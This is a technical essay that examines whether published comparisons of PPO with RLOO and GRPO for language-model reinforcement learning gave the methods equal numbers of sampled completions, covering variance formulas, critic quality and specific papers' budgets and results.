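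The variances of two methods are comparable only if their expected gradients are the same size. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives the variance from one prompt as proportional to (k − 1)/k² for Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, where k is the number of samples per prompt. At k = 1 the variance is zero only because the gradient is always zero, so it doesn't indicate a better estimate.

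Gong and colleagues also leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, PPO-style clipping and minibatches, the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and the Adam optimizer. In their formula, they assume that each step draws its prompts independently from the dataset. Real training draws them without replacement, which makes little difference when a step uses a few hundred prompts out of tens of thousands. But a step that covered all of a small dataset would have no between-prompt noise, so repeating prompts would have no drawback.

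The formulas' most important limitation is that they describe only one gradient step, so we can't use them to predict whether 600 steps of 512 completions beat 150 steps of 2,048. A less noisy gradient also doesn't guarantee a better model. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that variance is a minor problem in training on human preferences, because a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens. If they are right, extra completions help both methods less than the formulas suggest.

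### Groups in which every reward is the same

With automatically checked answers, some of the noise in a group baseline takes an extreme form: groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, which give RLOO and GRPO no gradient. For a prompt with success rate p, the probability of such a group is

pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ

| Success rate | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
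| 10% or 90% | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 1% or 99% | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

When Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems using GRPO with k = 8, the share of completions in groups with identical rewards rose from about 60% to over 80% during training. Huang and colleagues point out that such completions take up training time as well as generation time, unless the code drops them before computing their gradients, which it would multiply by zero.

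Xu and Ding treat groups with identical rewards as a separate penalty, which multiplies GRPO's variance by 1/(1 − the probability of identical rewards). With p = 0.1 and k = 8, that is a factor of 1.76, on top of the noise in the baseline. For RLOO, at least, this would count the same noise twice. With p = 0.1 and k = 2, the two answers get different rewards 18% of the time, with advantages of +1 and −1. Otherwise, both advantages are zero. The average squared advantage across all groups is 0.18, which is exactly the 2σ² that the RLOO formula gives. RLOO's signal therefore comes from infrequent but large advantages, and the variance formula already accounts for the groups that provide no signal.

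The usefulness of PPO's gradient from these groups depends on the critic. With p = 0.1 and a perfect critic, each failure has an advantage of −0.1 and each success +0.9. Failures make up 90% of the completions but supply, on average, only 10% of the gradient, so PPO learns only a little from a group of eight failures. If the policy can't solve the problem at all, the true gradient is zero, and any gradient PPO gets comes from the critic's error.

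One remedy for RLOO and GRPO is to keep sampling a prompt until it has produced at least one success and one failure. Xu and Ding calculate that this takes 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 completions on average, where p is the prompt's success rate. That is 3 completions at a success rate of 50%, about 10 at 10%, and about 100 at 1%.

Learned reward models mostly avoid the problem because they give scores on a continuous scale, so two different answers almost never tie. This is one reason a result from training on human preferences may not carry over to maths problems, even at the same k.

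### What repeated prompts do to the critic

Extra completions eventually affect PPO's baseline, because the critic trains on their rewards. If the policy solves a prompt half the time, a single completion gives the critic a training target of either 0 or 1, both far from the true value of 0.5. With eight completions, fitting the critic to all eight rewards amounts to fitting it to their average, which is typically within about 0.18 of 0.5. But if the total number of completions is fixed, the critic then trains on an eighth as many prompts.

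Whether PPO's critic gains more from varied prompts or from repeated samples of the same prompt probably depends on how it makes its predictions. A critic that generalises well can average out noise across similar prompts, so it should gain more from variety. Repeated samples are more useful when training returns to the same prompts many times, as in ten passes through a small dataset, because the critic can then partly memorise each prompt's success rate.

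PPO's baseline improves later than RLOO's. RLOO uses a group's rewards in that group's own baselines, whereas PPO normally computes its advantages before training the critic, so the rewards affect only later predictions. This order also helps avoid biasing the gradient. Choi and colleagues, who train a small value predictor alongside the policy, compute their baselines before updating the predictor so that a completion's reward can't affect its own baseline.

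Extra samples from the same prompt also help the critic mainly at the start of the text. Eight completions of one prompt soon diverge, and after that each partial answer usually has only one reward as its target, as it would with k = 1.

Research on predicting the length of a model's answers is relevant here only by analogy. In *Robust Length Prediction*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to predict from the prompt alone how many tokens a language model would write. Like a critic, such a network has to learn the typical value of a random outcome from samples. One experiment held the total number of sampled answers fixed and varied the number per prompt from 1 to 16.

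On GSM8K, one answer for each of the 7,473 prompts worked best. On long documents, repeated answers helped. Three answers per prompt from Qwen-2.5-7B, with a third as many prompts, gave an average error of 57.8 tokens, compared with 67.9 for a competing predictor with one answer for every prompt. Only a little of that improvement came from the better predictor, since a simpler version of the study's own method had an error of 65.4 with single answers. On chat prompts, most of the improvement came from the better predictor. The competing predictor's error was 138.5, while the study's method had an error of 130.6 with single answers and 128.3 with repeated ones.

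A critic for checked answers probably has less to gain from repeated samples than the networks in the length study did. Some answers in that study were two to four times as long as the typical answer to the same prompt, so a single sample could be very misleading, whereas a reward of 0 or 1 can't be off by more than 1. But repeated samples have an advantage in PPO that they didn't have in the length study, where the model never changed. PPO's policy changes at every step, so eight rewards drawn in one step all come from the current policy, while eight rewards from separate visits to the prompt mostly come from earlier versions of it.

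## What did the best-known comparisons hold equal?

In the best-known comparison of PPO with RLOO, Ahmadian and colleagues appear to have given both methods the same prompts per step and the same number of steps, but different numbers of completions. RLOO drew two or four completions per prompt (k = 2 or 4), and PPO apparently drew one. RLOO at k = 4 beat PPO by 10 to 32 percentage points, and Ahmadian and colleagues conclude that PPO is "not the right tool" for training on human preferences. They report neither PPO's k nor the total number of completions, so readers have to infer both.

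The models, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B, are several generations old, and the result is now mainly of historical interest. But the paper reports results for enough intermediate methods to show roughly where RLOO's lead came from.

### The experiments

Ahmadian and colleagues trained Pythia on two datasets, TL;DR and Anthropic-HH, and Llama only on Anthropic-HH. In each of these three settings, every method that used a reward model used the same one. TL;DR has about 116,000 Reddit posts to summarise, and Anthropic-HH has about 112,000 pairs of chatbot replies in which people marked the better one.

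GPT-4 then compared each trained model's answers on 1,000 held-out prompts with reference answers from the dataset. The win rate is the share of these comparisons that the trained model won. With 1,000 prompts, chance alone gives each win rate a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points.

Besides PPO and RLOO, the study included four other methods:

- REINFORCE with a moving-average baseline subtracts the average of all rewards so far in training, which is the same number for every prompt.
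- Vanilla policy gradient (vanilla PG) is PPO with λ = 1 and no clipping. It keeps the critic.
- RAFT draws k completions, picks the one with the highest reward and trains the model to imitate it.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the human preference pairs themselves and generates no completions.

The win rates below are in per cent. The completion counts are inferred.

| Method | k | Completions, TL;DR | TL;DR | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
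|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 307,200 | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Vanilla PG | 1 | 307,200 | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE, moving average | 1 | 307,200 | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RAFT | 2 | 614,400 | 72.1 | 37.7 | 58.4 |
| RAFT | 4 | 1,228,800 | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| RLOO | 2 | 614,400 | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO | 4 | 1,228,800 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| DPO | none | 0 | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

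### How many completions did each method generate?

On TL;DR, every method trained for 600 steps with a "rollout batch-size" of 512. The paper doesn't say whether that means 512 prompts or 512 completions. If it means completions, RLOO at k = 4 used 128 prompts per step and generated 307,200 completions, the same as PPO. If it means prompts, RLOO generated 1,228,800.

The best evidence that 512 refers to prompts is a remark about RAFT. Ahmadian and colleagues write that RLOO at k = 2 uses half as many samples as RAFT at k = 4 for the same number of steps. This can be true only if the number of completions per step grows with k, because with a fixed 512 completions per step, both would use the same number of samples. They also list longer sampling time as a drawback of RLOO, which is consistent with this reading.

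The length of the Pythia runs on Anthropic-HH is weaker evidence that each step used 512 prompts. The runs lasted 393 steps, which at 512 prompts per step would be 201,216 prompts, or two passes over about 100,600. This is plausible because the dataset has about 112,000 prompts before long ones are removed, and the Llama runs on it lasted two passes.

The value of k for PPO is also an inference. The paper gives k only for RLOO and RAFT, and describes REINFORCE as working without multiple samples. PPO and vanilla PG appear beside REINFORCE with no k, so they presumably used one completion per prompt, as is usual.

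The algorithms seem to have at least taken the same number of gradient steps. Each took two per batch, or 1,200 over the TL;DR run. With RLOO drawing four completions per prompt, each of its steps would have averaged over 1,024 completions, compared with 256 for PPO.

Ahmadian and colleagues made one comparison by completions generated, plotting test reward against the total number of samples for RLOO and RAFT. RLOO reached a higher reward with the same number of samples. The plot leaves out PPO, which had the largest difference in budgets.

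RAFT's budget includes completions it never trains on, since at k = 4 it generates four per prompt and imitates one. Ahmadian et al. cite ReMax (Li et al., 2023) as another method that generates extra samples to reduce variance, and say they chose to study RLOO because it makes full use of its samples. In a generation-matched comparison, all of ReMax's extra samples would count toward its budget.

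### Where did RLOO's lead come from?

REINFORCE has no critic but, like PPO, draws only one completion per prompt, so its row splits RLOO's lead over PPO into two parts. On TL;DR, REINFORCE leads PPO by 3.1 points and RLOO at k = 4 leads REINFORCE by 7.2, for a total of 10.3. On Anthropic-HH, the corresponding gaps are 8.7 and 5.8 points for Pythia (14.5 in total) and 23.3 and 8.8 points for Llama (32.1 in total).

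REINFORCE's gain over PPO can't come from extra completions, since both generated the same number. That gain makes up 30% of RLOO's lead over PPO on TL;DR, and on Anthropic-HH it makes up 60% for Pythia and 73% for Llama. RLOO's extra completions therefore account for the smallest share of its largest lead, the one with Llama.

The second part mixes two changes. RLOO replaces the moving average with a baseline specific to each prompt and averages the gradient over four times as many completions. Both changes reduce noise without changing the expected gradient, so the second part, if it isn't due to chance, must come from lower noise. This is slightly at odds with the paper's argument that gradient noise is a minor concern when fine-tuning a pretrained model.

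Vanilla PG and RLOO at k = 2 allow a finer split:

| Change | TL;DR | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO to vanilla PG (λ = 1, no clipping) | +2.8 | +7.2 | +20.3 |
| Vanilla PG to REINFORCE (moving average instead of critic) | +0.3 | +1.5 | +3.0 |
| REINFORCE to RLOO, k = 2 | +3.5 | +9.7 | +6.9 |
| RLOO, k = 2 to k = 4 | +3.7 | −3.9 | +1.9 |
| Total | +10.3 | +14.5 | +32.1 |

The variance formulas from the previous section help interpret the third row. With the number of prompts fixed, RLOO at k = 2 has the same gradient noise as a method that draws one completion per prompt and has a perfect baseline. Moving from REINFORCE to RLOO at k = 2 therefore reduces gradient noise as much as giving REINFORCE a perfect critic would, but it takes twice as many completions. In theory, a good enough critic could have given single-sample PPO most of this gain.

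No critic could do the same for the fourth row, because at k = 4 the noise from sampling completions falls to a third of what single-sample PPO would have with a perfect critic. PPO could match that only by generating more completions. In practice, moving from k = 2 to k = 4 helped in two settings and hurt in the third, by 3.9 points. That drop is a little under twice the standard error of the difference, so it may be chance.

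RAFT is further evidence that extra completions help by themselves. It has no baseline, yet with four completions per prompt (k = 4) it did better than every single-sample method in the study. It beat REINFORCE by 2.5, 4.2 and 8.0 points in the three settings, while RLOO beat REINFORCE by 7.2, 5.8 and 8.8. RAFT and RLOO are different algorithms, so the gap between their margins doesn't measure the value of RLOO's baseline.

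Two of the paper's conclusions come from comparisons with equal budgets. RLOO beat RAFT at the same k in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 9.9 points. Vanilla PG and REINFORCE both beat PPO when all three drew one completion per prompt, which supports the claim that PPO's extra components hurt more than they helped in these experiments. The claim that RLOO is better than a method with a critic has much weaker support, because every RLOO run had at least twice as many completions per prompt.

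### How strong was the PPO baseline?

Vanilla PG is PPO with two features switched off, which anyone running PPO can do. For Llama, this raised the win rate from 32.0% to 52.3%. Removing clipping probably explains little of that gain, since Ahmadian and colleagues report that clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average and that removing it gave at most a slight boost. The choice of λ is a more likely cause, since they found that lower values gave lower rewards on the same model and dataset. However, their training details don't give the λ used for PPO's win rates.

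Vanilla PG therefore better represents what a critic can do. RLOO at k = 4 beat it by 7.5 points on TL;DR and, on Anthropic-HH, by 7.3 points with Pythia and 11.8 with Llama. These leads are substantial, but RLOO again drew four completions per prompt to vanilla PG's one.

The critic seems to have contributed little. REINFORCE did slightly better than vanilla PG in all three settings, even though vanilla PG's critic uses the prompt and REINFORCE's moving average does not. The two methods also differ in that vanilla PG treats each token as a separate action, while REINFORCE treats the whole completion as one. Still, an accurate critic should have given vanilla PG an advantage. Perhaps these critics were inaccurate, in which case the study is weak evidence about how RLOO would compare with a well-trained critic.

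PPO's answers were also strangely short. The Llama model trained with PPO wrote 16.5 tokens on average, a sentence or so, and the one trained with RLOO at k = 4 wrote 60.6. Across the methods, win rates follow length closely:

| Method (Llama, Anthropic-HH) | Average length in tokens | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 16.5 | 32.0% |
| Vanilla PG | 39.1 | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE, moving average | 47.2 | 55.3% |
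| RAFT, k = 2 | 52.8 | 58.4% |
| RLOO, k = 2 | 58.6 | 62.2% |
| RLOO, k = 4 | 60.6 | 64.1% |
| RAFT, k = 4 | 62.4 | 63.3% |
| DPO | 104.4 | 61.9% |

GPT-4 had to pick the more helpful reply, and a reply of 16 tokens often can't be very helpful. GPT-4 may also have favoured longer replies just for being longer. Its preferences can't be the whole explanation, because RLOO also earned higher scores from the reward model, although reward models can also give longer replies higher scores. A PPO run that ends in one-sentence replies has probably gone wrong in some way that better settings could fix. DPO's result also suggests this, since DPO generated no completions and still beat PPO by 29.9 points.

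The difference in length also makes the token budgets more unequal than the completion counts are. At the final lengths, four RLOO completions total about 242 tokens per prompt, almost 15 times PPO's 16.5. These lengths come from the finished models, so the ratio during training was probably different.

Tuning gave RLOO no clear advantage. Ahmadian and colleagues tried three learning rates for RLOO and two for PPO, but chose the lowest, 1e-6, for both. The next value they tried was ten times higher, so they may have missed a better setting in between.

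*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, a reproduction of OpenAI's summarisation work, used a learning rate in that range, 3e-6. It trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with PPO on TL;DR, using the same learning rate for every size and repeating each run with four random seeds. Win rates rose with model size, and the two larger models beat OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model. PPO can therefore work well on the task and 6.9-billion-parameter model that Ahmadian and colleagues used. The two studies' win rates aren't directly comparable, because one used GPT-3.5 as the judge and the other GPT-4.

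According to the reproduction, OpenAI's original PPO run used about 1 million completions. In Ahmadian and colleagues' TL;DR experiment, PPO generated 307,200, less than a third as many, while RLOO at k = 4 generated about 1.23 million. RLOO's total was therefore closer than PPO's to that of OpenAI's original run. The published results don't show how much of RLOO's 10.3-point lead would have remained if PPO had run for 1 million completions.

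*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* also shows that small coding decisions can weaken PPO. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, has to be off, because otherwise the probability ratios that PPO clips differ from 1 before the policy has changed. The code also has to read the reward at the token that marks the end of the text, because the reward model's scores at earlier tokens are almost always negative and mean little. If the code treats that end token as padding during training, the model may never learn to stop. There is no sign that Ahmadian and colleagues made any of these mistakes, but a weak PPO result is hard to interpret without ruling them out.

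### Later comparisons with GRPO

More recent papers mostly compare PPO with GRPO, often as a side experiment in a study of something else. Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026) state k unusually clearly in *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model to call software tools for users who write in languages other than English, drawing one completion per prompt with PPO and eight with GRPO. In their main comparison, the GRPO model got 66.9% of calls fully right and the PPO model got 58.4%.

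They describe the training budgets as identical. In one set of results, they fixed the number of epochs, or passes over the prompts, for every method. PPO drew one completion per prompt and GRPO drew eight, so equal passes would mean eight times as many completions for GRPO. They attribute GRPO's lead to scaling rewards within a group, whereas PPO scales them across a whole batch of unrelated prompts. That may be right, but the extra completions could also explain the lead, and they didn't run PPO with eight completions per prompt.

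The paper's own figures also disagree about the size of the lead, and even about who won:

| Result reported by Chauhan and colleagues | PPO | GRPO | GRPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison, best checkpoint | 58.4% | 66.9% | +8.5 |
| Token-weighting experiment, no extra weighting | 45.4% | 55.3% | +9.9 |
| Stability analysis, no extra weighting | 58.4% | 55.3% | −3.1 |
| Fixed number of epochs | 48.4% | 51.5% | +3.1 |

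The 66.9% figure appears only once, while 55.3% also appears in two other tables as GRPO's best result. If 55.3% is correct, PPO did better, at 58.4%, with an eighth as many completions per prompt. The fixed-epoch results slightly favour GRPO. The percentages fit a test set of about 235 examples, on which 3.1 points is roughly seven answers. On a second test set, where most of the tools hadn't appeared in training, GRPO led by 4.9 points.

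Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AgentArk*, compared PPO and GRPO while training one model to imitate the reasoning of several models in debate. They trained on four datasets and tested on two, which gives eight comparisons. PPO scored higher in six, but the averages were 51.4% for PPO and 51.1% for GRPO, and no difference exceeded 0.7 points. Elsewhere, they write that GRPO reached higher accuracy.

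They also describe PPO in two incompatible ways. In one passage, PPO uses a learned value function, as it normally does. In another, it computes advantages from the mean and standard deviation of several outputs for the same input, as GRPO does. If the second description is right, the experiment compared two nearly identical methods, so one would expect a near-tie.

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, also found a near-tie. They used verl to train a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After 250 steps, the reward was 0.5665 with PPO and 0.5747 with GRPO. Accuracy makes up 90% of this reward and correct formatting the rest, so the gap equals about 0.9 percentage points of accuracy if both models formatted their answers equally well. If they kept verl's default of one completion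 per prompt for PPO and gave both methods the same number of prompts, PPO nearly matched GRPO with at most half as many completions.

Two papers from 2025 did find differences between the algorithms, though only one found a clear winner. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* found PPO much weaker than GRPO for tiny models of 1 to 16 million parameters. PPO improved models that simply answered but worsened models that checked their own steps. The paper attributes this to self-checking making the expected reward harder to predict, perhaps too hard for a critic of that size. That would be a weakness of PPO itself, which extra completions might not fix.

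*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) replaced GRPO with PPO on Countdown, using one random seed. Models with 3 and 7 billion parameters improved faster per gradient update with PPO than with GRPO, but a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned only the answer format. In the final results, PPO produced 32 correct answers out of 32 samples on more problems than GRPO did, while GRPO produced at least one correct answer on more problems.

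| Comparison | k, PPO v other method | Total completions | Result, PPO v other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmadian and colleagues, TL;DR | 1 v 4 (PPO's inferred) | 307,200 v 1,228,800 (inferred) | 67.6% v 77.9% |
| Ahmadian and colleagues, HH, Pythia | 1 v 4 (PPO's inferred) | 201,216 v 804,864 (inferred) | 29.2% v 43.7% |
| Chauhan and colleagues | 1 v 8 | Unreported | 58.4% v 66.9%, or 58.4% v 55.3% |
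| Luo and colleagues | Unknown | Unknown | 51.4% v 51.1% |
| Kim and colleagues | Unknown | Unknown | Reward of 0.5665 v 0.5747 |
| *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* | Unknown | Unknown | PPO much weaker |
| *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* | Unknown | Unknown | Depends on the measure |

Marking down whichever method drew more completions would not reliably correct these results, because extra samples per prompt don't always help. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* varied GRPO's group size on Countdown, and the larger groups did worse. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy fell from 85% to 78%, and the share of problems with all 32 answers correct fell from 66% to 46%. The only reliable way to measure the effect of the extra completions is to give them to PPO as well.

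## What happens when PPO gets the same number of samples per prompt?

When PPO and GRPO both draw eight completions per prompt on maths problems, their final scores differ by about one percentage point. In the same experiments, redesigning PPO's critic made a much larger difference, raising PPO's average score by 7 to 8 points without generating any more completions.

### Eight completions each

*TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base on about 30,000 maths problems. Each step used 512 completions, eight for each of 64 prompts. PPO ran with λ = 1, so the critic's errors couldn't bias its gradient.

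The table gives average accuracy in per cent. "Maths" covers seven maths benchmarks, and "other" covers three tests of general reasoning that the training didn't target.

| Method (k = 8) | 4B, maths | 4B, other | 8B, maths | 8B, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.0 | 24.1 | 23.1 | 44.8 |
| GRPO | 35.4 | 65.6 | 38.5 | 65.2 |
| PPO | 34.6 | 62.8 | 37.5 | 67.6 |
| SPPO | 35.6 | 64.5 | 38.0 | 67.8 |
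| VAPO, rerun | 32.0 | 62.7 | 37.6 | 66.7 |
| TPPO | 41.6 | 66.9 | 45.9 | 69.7 |

SPPO, VAPO and TPPO are all versions of PPO with a different critic or a different way of using it.

GRPO's lead over ordinary PPO in maths comes almost entirely from one benchmark, Minerva, where it scored 6.4 points higher with the smaller model and 5.2 higher with the larger one. Averaged over the other six maths benchmarks, PPO is 0.1 points ahead with the smaller model and about 0.25 points behind with the larger. On the general tests, GRPO is 2.8 points ahead with one model and 2.4 behind with the other. Wang and colleagues report no repeated training runs for these experiments, so gaps of this size could be due to chance.

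They also don't give the number of steps in the maths runs, so one part of the match is unconfirmed. They measured the critics up to step 500, by which point a run had generated 256,000 completions and gone through the data about once.

The variance formulas predict roughly a near-tie. At k = 8, even a perfect prediction for each prompt reduces variance only about as much as adding one completion to every eight, and a real critic reduces it less.

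The tie didn't hold for every model. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 11.6% before training, 16.3% after PPO, 19.0% after GRPO and 19.9% after TPPO. GRPO must have used k = 8 here, because the study's only other setting was k = 1, and PPO presumably used k = 8 too.

### What the redesigned critic changes

TPPO's critic outputs a small adjustment at every token, and the running total of these adjustments determines its prediction, whereas an ordinary critic makes a separate prediction at every token.

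The total is in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Wang and colleagues derive this form from Bayes' rule. If the policy is equally likely to succeed or fail from some point in a solution, the log-odds are 0. If the next token is then twice as common in solutions that end up right as in those that end up wrong, the log-odds rise by log 2, or about 0.69, and the chance of success rises from 50% to 67%. For a fixed policy and a reward of 1 or 0, each new token always changes the true log-odds of success by adding a term in this way.

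The network isn't guaranteed to learn the true adjustments, because it trains only on whether the final answer was right. An ordinary critic trains on the same signal, but TPPO uses a cross-entropy loss instead of squared error. PPO with an ordinary critic and the cross-entropy loss also improved on standard PPO, but TPPO did better. TPPO with squared error deteriorated early in training.

TPPO beat PPO by 7.0 points on the smaller model and 8.4 on the larger one. Both drew eight completions per prompt, so extra samples can't explain the gain, and TPPO also led when both drew one. Changing the critic gained at least seven times as many points as switching from PPO to GRPO. The result of comparing PPO with GRPO therefore depends partly on which critic PPO uses.

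### A closer match, with uneven tuning

Kazemnejad and colleagues matched PPO with RLOO and GRPO more closely. All three methods drew eight completions for each of 64 prompts per step and ran for 1,000 steps on MATH and 650 on GSM8K. The models were RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B. PPO used λ = 1, and RLOO used the same clipping as PPO, which removes the main difference between the two apart from the baseline.

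Kazemnejad and colleagues describe the budget as eight passes over the data, or 64 completions per question. Their step counts imply slightly under six passes on either dataset, or about 45 completions per question. The comparison is still fair because every method trains for the same number of steps.

Tuning was less equal:

| Setting | PPO | RLOO and GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per prompt | 8, chosen from 8, 16 and 32 | 8 |
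| Completions per step | 512, chosen from 256 and 512 | 512 |
| Passes over each batch | 2, chosen from 1 and 2 | 2 |
| Sampling temperature | 0.6, chosen from 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Penalty for drifting from the starting model | 0.0001, chosen from four values | 0.003, chosen from five values |

Kazemnejad and colleagues used PPO's best settings for RLOO and GRPO and retuned only the drift penalty, which probably favoured PPO. Group baselines improve with more completions per prompt, so RLOO might have done better with 16 or 32. A low temperature makes completions more alike, so more groups have identical rewards and produce no gradient. To stabilise training, the team also set the drift penalty for RLOO and GRPO to 30 times PPO's, which keeps the model closer to where it started.

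The paper's main result is that a fourth method, VinePPO, had higher accuracy than PPO, RLOO and GRPO on both models and both datasets. Kazemnejad and colleagues plot the accuracies but give only one in the text, 42.8% for PPO on MATH with the 7-billion-parameter model.

VinePPO keeps PPO's policy update and settings but has no critic. It splits each solution into reasoning steps, samples nine completions from the policy at the start of each step, and uses the share of correct completions as the value. Accuracy on the 1.1-billion-parameter model rose as the number of completions per step went from one to three to nine.

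Since only the value estimates changed, VinePPO's lead over PPO shows that more accurate estimates help. But VinePPO may not be a better use of a sampling budget, because the equal budgets don't count the completions it generates to estimate values, about 90 for a ten-step solution.

### Larger runs: VAPO, DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero

The best-known result in which a critic beat a group baseline is from *VAPO* (2025). Yue, Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance trained Qwen2.5-32B with a heavily modified PPO, and the model scored 60.4% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. They compared this with the 50% that *DAPO* (2025) had reported for its improved version of GRPO on the same base model.

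The two runs have the same nominal budget per training step. Each draws 16 completions for each of 512 prompts, or 8,192 in all, and takes 16 gradient steps on them. Both papers average scores over 32 attempts at each test problem, with the same sampling settings. DAPO also refills its batch after dropping prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong, so it generates more than 8,192 completions whenever that happens. This refilling raised DAPO's score from 42 to its final 50.

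VAPO reached DAPO's score in 60% as many gradient steps, and its saving in completions was probably larger because DAPO generated extra completions to refill its batches. But Yue and colleagues trained VAPO's critic for 50 steps before the policy started learning. If each of those steps used a full batch, they added about 410,000 completions to the main run's roughly 2.56 million, a figure estimated from its 5,000 gradient steps.

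Part of VAPO's 10-point lead over DAPO comes from an imitation loss rather than the critic. This loss makes correct answers more likely, and DAPO has no such term. Without it, VAPO scored 54, which cuts the lead to 4 points. Three runs of full VAPO all peaked at 60 or 61, so its score is repeatable. Yue and colleagues used DAPO's earlier published score instead of rerunning it.

In the rerun by Wang and colleagues, VAPO fell below plain GRPO in maths on both models, by 3.4 points and 0.9 points. This is weaker evidence against VAPO than it looks:

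- Their description of the rerun lists VAPO's clipping, its length-dependent λ and its imitation loss, but not the early training of the critic. In the original study, removing that early training cut the score from 60 to 11.
- Each step had 512 completions, a sixteenth of the original number.
- VAPO's AIME scores in the rerun are all multiples of 1/120, which is what four attempts at 30 problems would produce. The stated protocol was 32 attempts, so these scores may be noisier than the others.

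*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) describes another large PPO run with many samples per prompt. The run drew 64 completions for each of 128 prompts, again 8,192 per step, and used λ = 1 with no drift penalty. The 32-billion-parameter model practically tied with DeepSeek's GRPO-trained version of the same base model. It scored 48.1% on AIME 2024, compared with 47.0% for DeepSeek's, and led by 0.6 points on MATH500 and 0.5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

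*Open-Reasoner-Zero* emphasizes speed more, reporting a tenth as many training steps as DeepSeek. But steps can differ in size, so this doesn't necessarily mean a tenth of the training budget. The comparison also relies on DeepSeek's published scores rather than a GRPO run on the team's own data and code.

All of these runs started from Qwen2.5-32B:

| Run | Baseline | Prompts × k per step | AIME 2024 |
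|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO, from the VAPO study | Critic | 8,192 × 1 | 5 |
| Plain GRPO, from the DAPO study | Group | 512 × 16 | 30 |
| DeepSeek's GRPO run | Group | Unknown | 47 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Critic | 128 × 64 | 48 |
| DAPO | Group | 512 × 16, plus refills | 50 |
| VAPO | Critic | 512 × 16 | 60 |

The plain PPO run and Open-Reasoner-Zero both use PPO, but their scores are 43 points apart. The two plain GRPO runs are 17 points apart. The result of comparing one PPO run with one GRPO run therefore depends heavily on the choice of runs.

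The number of samples per prompt probably isn't why the plain PPO run failed, since VAPO still scored 55 when Yue and colleagues cut it to one completion per prompt. The critic is a more likely cause. It started as a copy of a reward model, and the run used λ = 0.95. With that setting, the final reward's weight in a token's advantage falls to 0.6% a hundred tokens before the end. For most of a long solution, the advantages therefore came from a critic that had not yet learned to estimate values well. The model's answers became very short, and it stopped reasoning before answering.

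Other teams have also found that PPO is sensitive to λ. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that PPO did considerably worse than GRPO on MATH at λ = 0.95 but came close to it at λ = 1. In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*'s test, the training reward rose quickly and settled at about 0.8 with λ = 1, but rose slowly and fluctuated with λ = 0.95. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) cites another study, Logic-RL, in which PPO with λ = 1 clearly beat GRPO. Neither the survey nor DeepSeek's comparison gives k, so these findings are better evidence about λ than about how PPO's critic compares with group baselines.

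### How good are the critics?

To check PPO's critic, Kazemnejad and colleagues had the policy finish solutions 256 times from each reasoning step and measured how often the final answer was right. They counted a prediction as correct if it was within 0.05 of this success rate. On MATH with the 7-billion-parameter model, the PPO critic's accuracy started low and rose to 65%, while VinePPO's nine-sample estimates stayed between 70% and 90% throughout.

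VinePPO averages nine results, so its estimate can be 4/9 or 5/9 but nothing in between. Both are more than 0.05 away from one half, and VinePPO therefore misses the 0.05 tolerance at every position where the true chance of success is 50%. Its high score must come largely from positions where success or failure is almost certain, and the same may be true of the PPO critic's 65%.

A second test measured whether the critic could recognise a good next step. The policy generated five possible next steps from the same point in a solution, and the critic had to give its highest prediction to the best one. Random guessing would succeed one time in five. The PPO critic stayed near that level for most of training and improved only slightly.

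The same critics had an explained variance between 0.7 and 0.9, which looks healthy. Explained variance is the usual measure of a critic, and it is the share of the variation in true values that the predictions account for. The two findings are compatible because a critic can score well just by separating easy problems from hard ones. Suppose the true chance of success is sometimes 0.8 and sometimes 1.0 during an easy problem, and sometimes 0 and sometimes 0.2 during a hard one. A critic that always predicts 0.9 for the easy problem and 0.1 for the hard one has an explained variance of 0.94, but its predictions don't distinguish good steps from bad ones.

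The critic's errors also grew as a solution went on. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the critic partly memorises how solutions to the training problems begin, then becomes less accurate as they diverge. Their explanation fits the results at higher sampling temperatures, which make solutions more varied. VinePPO learned faster at these temperatures, while PPO did not benefit and broke down at a temperature of 1.0.

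Wang and colleagues tested whether the critic's prediction moves in the right direction as a solution unfolds. They stopped each solution at nine points, from 10% to 90% of its length, and ran 128 continuations from each point to measure the success rate. They then compared the change in success rate between neighbouring points with the change in the critic's prediction. In one example, a solution wrongly claimed that x = 0 was the only answer to an equation. The measured success rate fell by 99 percentage points, while the PPO critic's prediction rose by about 4.

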